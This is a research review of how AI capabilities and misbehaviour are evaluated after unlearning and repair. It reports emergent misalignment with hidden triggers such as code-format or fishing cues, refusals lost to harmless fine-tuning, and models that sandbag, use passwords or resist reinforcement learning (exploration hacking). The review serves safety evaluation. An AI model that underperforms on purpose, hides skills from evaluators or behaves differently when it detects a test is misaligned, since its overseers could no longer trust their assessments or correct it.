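For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate (accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy) was at least 88% for every unlearning method tested, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived. But lucky guesses raise the rate, because all the questions were multiple-choice. If the original model scores 80% on questions with four options, a model that knows nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%. In that case, a rate of 88% means that the model regained 83% of the original's lead over guessing.

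Deeb and Roger got different results for facts they had taught the model themselves. They fine-tuned it on randomly generated names and years of birth, then made it unlearn them. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pre-training does, and that such facts are easier to remove. If so, experiments on newly taught facts, including the ones with invented authors, can make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pre-training.

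Deeb and Roger also used the birth years to check their method. They gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of the birth years, and its accuracy on the test questions reached at most 31.2%. This was little better than guessing, so the retraining itself had taught the model almost none of the answers.

It is also important to know that a recovery test can find a skill that is really there. Deeb and Roger therefore built a model that they knew was hiding facts. They taught it the birth years while changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to stop giving some of the answers. Accuracy on the hidden years was 35% after the unlearning and quickly rose to 83% with retraining on other years. (Password-locked models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a secret word, can serve the same purpose.)

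The method can't be used for skills such as programming, because practice on one set of problems helps with others. An evaluator then has to retrain the model on data that don't demonstrate the skill, or compare it with a model that never had the skill.

### Models that never learned the material

Deeb and Roger point out that the number of training steps to recovery means little without a baseline. The best baseline is an otherwise identical model that has never seen the material, but producing one normally requires a new round of pre-training.

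In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models to test whether leaving dangerous biology out of the training data would protect openly released models, whose weights anyone can retrain. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list compiled from research papers on biological threats. The strictest version of this filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pre-training, and the models' general abilities did not noticeably suffer.

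The researchers then retrained the models in two ways, one of which used Wikipedia articles unrelated to the biology in question. The filtered models' scores on the biology tests did not change. For comparison, the researchers had also applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects, to an unfiltered model. That model had scored about as low as the filtered ones, but the same retraining quickly undid its protection. The unrelated articles could hardly have taught it the biology, so it must have still contained that knowledge after circuit breaking.

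The other used 305 million tokens of papers on the dangerous subjects themselves. Here the filtered models had the chance to learn, and they still resisted 10,000 steps of training, more than ten times as many as models protected after pre-training could withstand. Earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred steps. A model that recovers in 50 steps when a filtered model of the same size needs thousands is using something it already had.

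Filtering removed knowledge but not the ability to use it. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant paper well when the researchers put its summary in the context. A model that has never learned the subject could therefore score well on an evaluation that allows web search, so a recovery test for knowledge should be run without web search or supplied text.

Scores can also rise without a model regaining old knowledge or learning anything new. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on papers that another model had rewritten to contain false biology, and this often raised their scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models better at using clues in the questions. Such clues are common, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the original version of the test. The scores rose even after the researchers had removed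 the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Without a control model that never had the knowledge, an evaluator could easily mistake such a gain for recovery.

### Elicitation and creation

The same question arises when training improves a model. Developers often credit reinforcement learning with giving models new reasoning skills, but it may only make them use skills they already have. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two. *Elicitation* makes a model more likely to do things that were already within its reach, and *creation* extends that reach.

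Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $R(x,y)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

$$q^*(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training of this kind multiplies the probabilities the model started with. If a correct answer was 500 times less likely than a wrong one, it becomes the more likely of the two once its reward exceeds the wrong answer's by more than $\beta\log 500$, or about $6.2\beta$. The score can then jump, even though the model could already produce the correct answer before training. An answer with zero probability would stay at zero, but language models give almost every text some tiny probability. Li and Liu therefore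 ask what a model can produce in practice within a stated budget for sampling and search. They call these behaviours the model's *accessible support* and distinguish four cases.

| Before training, the behaviour is | Effect of training |
|---|---|
| Common | Makes it more reliable (elicitation) |
| Rare, but found by sampling many answers | Makes it frequent (elicitation) |
| At the end of a long chain of unlikely steps | Needs search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps, and can count as creation |
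| Out of practical reach | Needs new information or a different kind of training (creation) |

For a recovery test, this suggests sampling the damaged model many times before retraining it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. The questions must be ones the model can't answer by luck, which rules out multiple choice.

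Repeated sampling can miss a skill that retraining would easily restore. After the answer-only training, Sheikh's worst-damaged model solved 1.1% of the problems, and half of its responses were no longer than 22 tokens. Hundreds more samples might mostly have stopped just as early, yet five retraining updates brought the model to 91.5%. Whether retraining seems to have created a skill also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. The skill looks new relative to the damaged model, but the original base model already had it. Li and Liu's paper is a position paper without experiments, and they acknowledge that there is no single agreed measure of accessible support. Its main use here is to make evaluators state which earlier model they are comparing with and how thoroughly they searched it for the skill.

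### When the skill does not come back

A failed recovery test is harder to interpret than a successful one. The skill may be erased, or the evaluator may have chosen the wrong retraining data, as in Yoon and colleagues' experiment with the authors' names. The evaluator may also have chosen the wrong learning rate. Deeb and Roger tested a model whose developers had trained it to resist fine-tuning, and recovered the hidden information only after an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths. They also warn that their method could fail if a model stored each hidden fact in a different part of its weights, because retraining it to reveal one fact would not help recover the others.

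Another possibility is that the model has become hard to train at all. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes over the data. The two versions scored about the same on a standard test, 15.2% and 15.8%, but the 32-pass version improved much less under later reinforcement learning. Its weights changed less during that training, even though the training signal was stronger. It could improve again after the researchers moved its weights partway back to the original model's and reset the small groups of weights most responsible for its overconfidence.

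Liu and colleagues' result suggests that slow relearning does not always mean a skill is gone, although they were not trying to recover lost skills. One way to check would be to teach the damaged model something new and unrelated. If it also learns that more slowly than an undamaged model does, its failure to recover the old skill is weak evidence that the skill was erased.

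## Whether harmful behaviour caused by fine-tuning, and its repair, last

Brief retraining can bring back a skill that a model seemed to have lost, and it may also bring back behaviour that a developer wanted to remove. Fine-tuning can make a model harmful, and more fine-tuning can make it pass safety tests again. But the harmful behaviour may still appear on other prompts, or return with the next round of training.

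### How insecure code produced a harmful model

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer with a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful data from a narrow area.

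*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not appear after training on either of two control datasets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code, but requested by users for educational purposes. The educational control suggests that flawed code alone isn't enough to cause the effect, and that it matters whether the answers seem to be written with harmful intent.

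OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect and also found it in models trained on incorrect advice about eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice was asked for ten ways to get money quickly and first suggested robbing a bank.

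Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause in the model's activations. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which people can interpret. One feature became much more active after the harmful fine-tuning. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made such answers less common.

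Their explanation is that a model learns in pre-training to imitate many kinds of people, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits. If so, the harmful training mostly changes how the model tends to behave and teaches it little that is new. The change would then be easy to reverse, but the repaired model would still be able to behave badly.

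### A repair with 120 examples

Reversing the change was easy. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. By OpenAI's count, 30 updates of four examples each, or 120 examples, brought the rate of misaligned answers to 0%, though the paper also gives the number of examples as 200 and, in its abstract, as "a few hundred". Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 updates.

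The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests, where all the harmful behaviours decreased but some were still above their original level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour, while training on the original subject comes closer to undoing it.

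On general questions, the choice of repair data seems to matter little. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined 12 sources of misalignment with 12 sources of repair data in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Most repair sources left little misalignment, whatever had caused it, and the same was true for a Llama and an OLMo model.

### Clean answers until the prompt looks like code

The standard test for emergent misalignment has eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The evaluator collects many answers to each, and another model judges them. In the original experiment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble programming tasks. A repair could therefore look complete on plain questions and still fail on prompts like those in the harmful training data.

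*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The researchers asked each model the eight questions twice, once plainly and once with a system prompt that told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The format was the cue, and the instruction did not ask for a harmful answer.

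After 10,000 examples of good chat, the models almost never gave misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the cue, they gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, even with the cue.

The effect is small but worth reporting. The researchers collected 100 answers per question from each of three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400, and those ten came mostly from two of the eight questions. The repair had removed most of the misalignment even when the cue was present. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different set of harmless data.

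### Mixing good and bad data

The effect was much larger when the researchers combined the insecure code and the good chat in one training set than when they used the chat as a later repair. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers for GPT-4o.

| Fine-tuning data | Plain questions | With the coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
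| Mixture with 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |

An evaluator who uses the cue needs about 12 answers from the model trained on the 20% mixture to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, but about 730 after that model is repaired. GPT-4.1 trained on the 20% mixture gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time with the cue and at most 2.1% of the time without it.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmful data can shift a model's behaviour everywhere, or teach it to behave differently when certain features appear in the prompt. When chat and code examples are mixed, the chat examples keep discouraging bad behaviour in ordinary conversation while the code examples keep encouraging it near code, so training pushes the model to learn the distinction. When the chat examples come after the code examples, nothing encourages the bad behaviour any longer.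 This may be why it fades even near code, although the study did not test that explanation.

The cue can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its score on a truthfulness test that didn't mention fish stayed the same.

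The educational version of the insecure code, one of the original controls, can also cause misalignment that plain questions rarely reveal. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o, the rate with the same kind of prompt was only 0.3%.

Some cues that trigger harmful behaviour are hard to guess. *Inoculation prompting* adds to harmful training examples an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to repeat it without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to training data that could lead GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler. In most runs, this prevented the models from doing so as long as the system prompt was empty. When given the instruction, they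 called themselves Hitler almost every time, and they still did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt any unexpected characters. An evaluator who doesn't know the training data would have little reason to try that prompt.

These experiments used small rounds of supervised fine-tuning, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning then received further safety training. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

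*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, compared four ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. The best was to mix in general training examples, chosen because an aligned model predicts them much better than a misaligned one does. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this selection method, but it is a form of mixing, so a test with cues is needed to show whether it prevents the misalignment or only hides it.

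Measurements inside the model might help detect misalignment that standard tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that the feature linked to dubious characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the standard test still showed no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on a mixture with 5% insecure code led to misaligned answers when the coding cue was present. Nobody has shown that the feature detects this hidden behaviour, but a rise in its activity would be a good reason to look for cues that trigger it.

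### Repeated cycles of damage and repair

A model can also pass every available test and still be easy to make harmful again. Rao, Gong and colleagues studied this in *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe financial advice, then risky advice again. They also tried the order safe, risky, safe. Each question in their data had both a safe and a risky answer. They asked the model the eight standard questions every 25 updates and collected 50 answers to each.

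Fine-tuning on the risky advice made the model misaligned, and about 40 safe examples made it behave well again. It stayed well-behaved through the second round of risky advice, so at first the repair seemed to have made it resistant.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to match, the repaired model became misaligned again after further training on risky advice. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

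Rao and colleagues write in their abstract that the rapid repair largely disappeared after length matching, but in their results section they stress the return of misalignment and still report early repair with matched lengths. Either way, the apparent resistance depended on a difference in answer length, which had nothing to do with whether the advice was safe. They don't establish why length mattered, but longer answers contain more tokens, so each safe example may have had more influence on the weights.

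The study covers one model, and all the training used adapters, so other models might relapse more slowly or not at all. It is weaker evidence against emergent misalignment in general than its title suggests, since the misalignment appeared in every setup. Its main lesson is that evaluators should match the good and bad data for length and other superficial features before concluding that a repair lasts.

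### Misalignment that returns despite a block

Another approach is to block the misalignment while the harmful training is going on. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, built on the finding that a small number of internal features control it. They identified 20 such features in the 20th layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the model on incorrect financial advice with an added penalty:

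$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{advice}}+\lambda\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^0)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^0-z_k)^2\right].$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$, $z_k^0$ is its activity in the original model on the same text, and the bracketed terms are averaged over the training tokens. $K^+$ contains the features whose activity rises with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those whose activity falls. The penalty is zero unless a feature's activity moves in the harmful direction, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

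After one pass over the data without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. A penalty strength of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a strength of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher strength. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, as intended. The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of harmful data. Averaged over six subjects, a strength of 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93% with little loss of coherence.

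When training continued for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. At a strength of 3,000, it reached about 32% after two passes. (The learning rate followed a different schedule in these longer runs, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the ones above.)

The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 blocked features had not become active again. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the relapsed model and found other features in the same layer that could also control misalignment. Adding those features to the penalty kept misalignment lower. When they replaced the relapsed model's activations in that layer with the original model's at each generated token, the misalignment disappeared. Longer training had evidently brought the misalignment back through other features, so a test that monitored only the original 20 would have missed it.

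This is a severe test, because the model kept training on harmful data. A repaired model would usually go on to train on harmless data, though that can cause problems too.

### Refusals that disappear after harmless fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. A model with weakened refusals gives helpful answers to dangerous questions, which is different from emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues' misaligned models gave bad answers to innocent questions, but the researchers found no strong effect when they gave the models a standard set of harmful requests.

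Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the loss of refusals in newer models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless instructions in five passes, then tested it on harmful requests. They did the same with two versions they had first given extra training in refusing. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each version answered.

| Version and type of fine-tuning | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
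|---|---|---|---|
| As released, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| With 256 extra safety examples, all weights | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples, all weights | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| As released, adapter only | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |

The two versions with extra safety training had perfect scores on the refusal test before the harmless fine-tuning, but both lost most of their refusals afterwards. The one with 256 extra examples ended up worse than the model as released. A perfect score on a refusal test is therefore a poor predictor of how well the refusals will survive. Using an adapter prevented the damage with 100 examples but not with 5,000.

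Guo and colleagues argue that the training harmed refusals much more than general ability. For Llama, the contrast is less clear than they suggest. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training this damaging is weak evidence of what careful fine-tuning would do. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows the contrast more clearly. After 100 examples, it answered 63.6% of harmful requests, up from 7.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

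Why would harmless examples have this effect? *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* offers a partial explanation. Let $s$ be the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, which for a harmful request means a refusal. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the probabilities of the next token $i$ in acceptable and unacceptable answers, and $p_i$ its probability in the new training data. In the simplest version of the theory, which treats all prompts as alike, one small update changes $s$ in proportion to

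$$s(1-s)\left[\sum_i(a_i-b_i)\,p_i-s\sum_i a_i^2+(1-s)\sum_i b_i^2\right].$$

The first sum is the pull of the training data. Harmless examples nearly always show an assistant doing what the user asked, so their opening words resemble compliance more than refusal, which makes the sum negative. The other two sums describe a pull away from whatever the model currently does. Refusals tend to begin with a few stock phrases, which makes $\sum a_i^2$ large. A model that nearly always refuses is therefore pulled towards complying. The theory describes the direction of small updates, but doesn't predict how many examples a collapse takes.

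The refusals were as easy to restore as to remove. Ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0% in the model trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did the same in the model trained on 5,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning left the model able to recognise harm and changed only whether it then refused, which means the refusals were suppressed, in the terms used earlier.

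Their best evidence for this comes from translating the activations of intermediate layers into words. They still found a growing signal for refusal in the damaged model, but a stronger one for compliance. They also restored 97% of the model's preference for refusing by copying in the undamaged model's activations from the last layer, but those activations almost directly determine the next word, so copying them would have restored refusals wherever the damage was. The quick retraining also leaves some doubt, because refusing is easy to learn and they didn't compare it with training a model that had never learned to refuse.

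Earlier safety training may make such recovery faster. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that models regained good behaviour faster than they had first acquired it, in experiments on refusals, emergent misalignment and the emotional tone of text. The paper's equation treats acceptable and unacceptable answers symmetrically, so a model that has been misaligned once might also become misaligned faster the second time.

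### Testing a repaired model

These studies suggest three conditions under which to test a repaired model: standard prompts, prompts that resemble the harmful training data, and further training.

Standard prompts can show that a repair has failed, but finding no misaligned answers is weak evidence that it worked unless the sample is large. If none of $n$ independent answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For the 400 answers that Rao and colleagues collected at each checkpoint, that limit is 0.75%, so a clean result would not rule out the 0.41% rate that Dubiński and colleagues found with the coding cue. The prompts should include both innocent questions and harmful requests, since emergent misalignment and lost refusals don't always occur together. They should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model can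 score perfectly on harmful requests by refusing everything.

Prompts meant to resemble the training data should copy its format, subject and stated purpose, first separately and then together. The model from before fine-tuning should get the same prompts, to check whether they cause bad answers even without the harmful training. If the harmful data came from agentic tasks, the test should include such tasks. Developers can write these prompts from their training records, but outside evaluators usually have to guess, which gives them much weaker grounds for calling a repair complete.

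To test whether the repair survives further training, an evaluator can make two copies of the repaired model. The evaluator trains the first on harmless data of the kind the developer expects to use next, then tests it again on both sets of prompts. The evaluator trains the second on a small amount of the original harmful data, and does the same to a model that has never been misaligned. If the never-misaligned model needs 1,000 examples before 10% of its answers are misaligned, and the repaired one needs only 200, then the repaired model needs 80% fewer, a saving calculated the same way as Ebbinghaus's for syllables. If both need about 1,000, the test has found no sign that the earlier harmful training makes the repaired model easier to misalign again.

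A developer who still has a checkpoint from before the harmful training can avoid much of this by going back to it and repeating only the useful training with clean data. If a lot of useful training came after the harmful data, repairing the current model takes less compute than repeating that training, but the developer then has to show through testing that the effects of the harmful data are gone, which reloading the checkpoint would have guaranteed.

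## How hard to try before calling a capability absent

A repaired model that gives only clean answers may still misbehave on a prompt nobody tried. Similarly, a model that scores low on a skill test may have the skill but need a different prompt to show it. The model also might not reveal what it can do, which *Safety Cases* (2024) gives as a reason developers find it hard to show that a dangerous capability is absent.

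The search also needs a rule about which prompts are allowed. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) allows any reasonable prompt that doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, a prompt can ask the model to answer as a professional French translator, but it can't include a French dictionary.

### Why a capable model may score low

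A model may fail because the prompt is poor in ways unrelated to the question. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The model may also refuse, or lack a tool it needs. An agent can fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA or a server goes down. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that people clear such obstacles when the aim is to find the upper limit of what an agent can do. This is practical for a few long tasks but not for hundreds.

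The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A model might do this to avoid restrictions or retraining, and a dishonest developer might train it to do so to hide a capability from inspectors. Developers could also cause sandbagging by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) suggests that training a model not to refuse might remove only its open refusals and leave it giving deliberately poor answers.

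### Six ways to look harder

| Method | What the evaluator needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Better instructions | Access to the model through prompts | The best wording is hard to find and differs between models |
| Worked examples in the prompt | A few correct answers | The model may not follow them |
| Tools and supporting software | Engineering time | A broken or unsuitable tool looks like a lack of skill |
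| More computation per answer | Money, and a way to pick the best attempt | Every attempt may repeat the same mistake |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A way to train the model, and correct demonstrations | Poor demonstrations limit the result, and good ones may teach the skill |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to train the model, a reliable grader and much computation | If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reward |

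The first four methods don't change the weights but can still change a score greatly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives an example in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

The results of supervised fine-tuning depend on the demonstrations, and human demonstrations may not suit a model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of AI agents that checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did on a set of research-engineering tasks. Training such an agent to work like a person could make it perform worse. Li and Liu note that very good demonstrations may teach the model a skill instead of revealing that it already had it.

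Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, since the model learns from its own graded attempts. In a common version called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and the training signal for attempt $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and spread of the rewards in that group. If all attempts earn the same reward, none is better than average and the rewards teach the model nothing. Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per question. More than 99% of the groups will contain no success, so nearly all the computation is wasted.

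A model's earlier training can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning works at all. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that when supervision was weak, Llama models learned substantially only if they had first been fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, rather than on final answers alone.

### Hiding a skill behind a password

Researchers can check an elicitation method the same way they check a recovery test, by trying it on a model known to have a hidden capability. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024, and later studies have used the same basic test.

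Researchers trained a strong model to give a strong model's answer when a password surrounded the question and a much weaker model's answer when there was no password. The resulting *password-locked* model performs well with the password and badly without it. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password, which they used only to measure how much there was to recover.

They locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, competition mathematics, finding bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. On the three tasks that require long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

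The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training the password-locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, made them better than Llama 7B but often left them far below their own performance with the password, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations by an earlier Claude and then tested it for dangerous skills.

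Recovery usually spread to other subjects. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, often even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked were not very effective.

One of the most successful reinforcement learning methods had the model answer 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the skill in programming and fault-finding. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a one-billion-parameter model that almost never found a correct solution. A model locked to produce random tokens did not improve at all.

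A toy experiment tested whether skills hidden by fine-tuning are unusually easy to recover. Small models that had learned to hide a skill from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still not very much. The larger models may also have been too easy to unlock. They had received special training in the hidden skill, which probably made it easier to recover than a naturally hidden one. The weak answers they imitated were also imperfect copies of good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point. Redwood Research adds that this kind of test can cover only skills researchers already know how to bring out, since otherwise they couldn't tell how much was missing.

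In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning as ways to elicit capabilities from password-locked models. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the methods that fine-tuned the model were generally the most effective.

### A contest between hiders and seekers

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had hidden capabilities. Evaluators usually don't know whether a model has any, so Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well evaluators do without that knowledge. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The others did not underperform in this way but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might arouse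 suspicion. A second team had to identify the underperforming models.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missed a sandbagger and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. One of the honest models was a small, well-known model that the first team had padded with layers that do nothing, to make it look larger. The investigators expected more from a model of that apparent size and mistook its ordinary errors for sandbagging.

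Prompting misled the investigators the most. They tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Unrelated text sometimes improved the honest models as much as or more than the sandbaggers, and each model responded to different prompts. One sandbagger, Cedar, had learned to imitate a real weaker model, and they found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

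The investigators did better in the second phase, when they could train the models. For each test, they took one correct solution by a stronger model, fine-tuned the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that improved most. This exposed Cedar as a sandbagger. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges that required tools, and the investigators ran out of time to train on those. Training Oak on other tasks didn't help, and they concluded that it wasn't sandbagging. A later check showed that one demonstration from the hacking challenges would have raised its score by about 35 points.

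Oak's results fit the 2024 finding that demonstrations from a subject where a model hides nothing do little to recover skills it hides elsewhere. Cedar hid its skill on many tests, so training on one often helped on others. Evaluators can't know in advance which kind of model they have, so it is safer to fine-tune on the task they will use to claim the capability is absent.

But one demonstration also improved honest models, by ten points in two cases. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves. Even Oak's 35-point gain overstates what it was hiding, since the password raised its score by only 13. The investigators classified two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and advise developers to train on examples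 of the evaluated task whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

Training against refusals had revealed hidden skills in earlier studies, but it failed to do so here. Refusals fell to almost zero, but test scores mostly declined too. The earlier studies had often used training data more similar to the tests.

### When reinforcement learning finds nothing

Jang and colleagues studied a harder case, which they call *exploration hacking*, where the model avoids the attempts that reinforcement learning would reward. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers, to follow various strategies for underperforming on programming or biology tests, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the skills.

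Some of these models improved and others did not, depending more on their strategy than on how reliably they followed it. One model tried to pick wrong answers on a four-option test. Its score rose from 25% to over 50% because its choices varied, so the training could reward those that happened to be correct. Another model chose answers by a fixed rule unrelated to their content, and its score did not improve.

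In further experiments, the models underperformed only when a cue in the prompt suggested a safety evaluation. Under the same training, the biology model improved without the cue but got worse with it. The unmodified model improved in both conditions, so the training method worked. Without that comparison, an evaluator might have taken the failure as evidence that the biology model lacked the skill.

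Supervised fine-tuning quickly undid the hiding. Ten updates raised the biology model's accuracy from 80% to 98% on prompts with the cue. The programming model recovered within about 100 updates on good solutions written by a smaller model. Jang and colleagues describe this as a basic check, because evaluators may have no correct demonstrations of a truly dangerous task. They also used narrow fine-tuning to create the hiding, which probably makes it easier to reverse than hiding a model develops by itself.

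Given these results, a failure to elicit a capability by prompting alone is weak evidence that it is absent if there is any reason to suspect sandbagging. Failed reinforcement learning is stronger evidence if an otherwise similar model improves under the same training, but even then the model being tested may have avoided the successful attempts. The best evidence of absence is that good demonstrations of the task itself also fail to help. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training when they have enough information about the training, and do so more often when they pick up that information from their surroundings than when the developer states it. Such reasoning is still far from successfully resisting training, which they showed only in models they had trained to resist.

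### Looking for signs of pretence

Outside evaluators often can't train the model they are testing, so a way to detect sandbagging without training would be useful to them. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes asking a model data-analysis questions with and without a warning that models scoring too high will have the relevant skill removed. A lower score with the warning suggests deliberate underperformance. The comparison misses a model that also holds back without the warning. The system prompt in this set-up also tells the model to underperform covertly, so the test measures whether a model will do so when told to more than whether it would choose to on its own.

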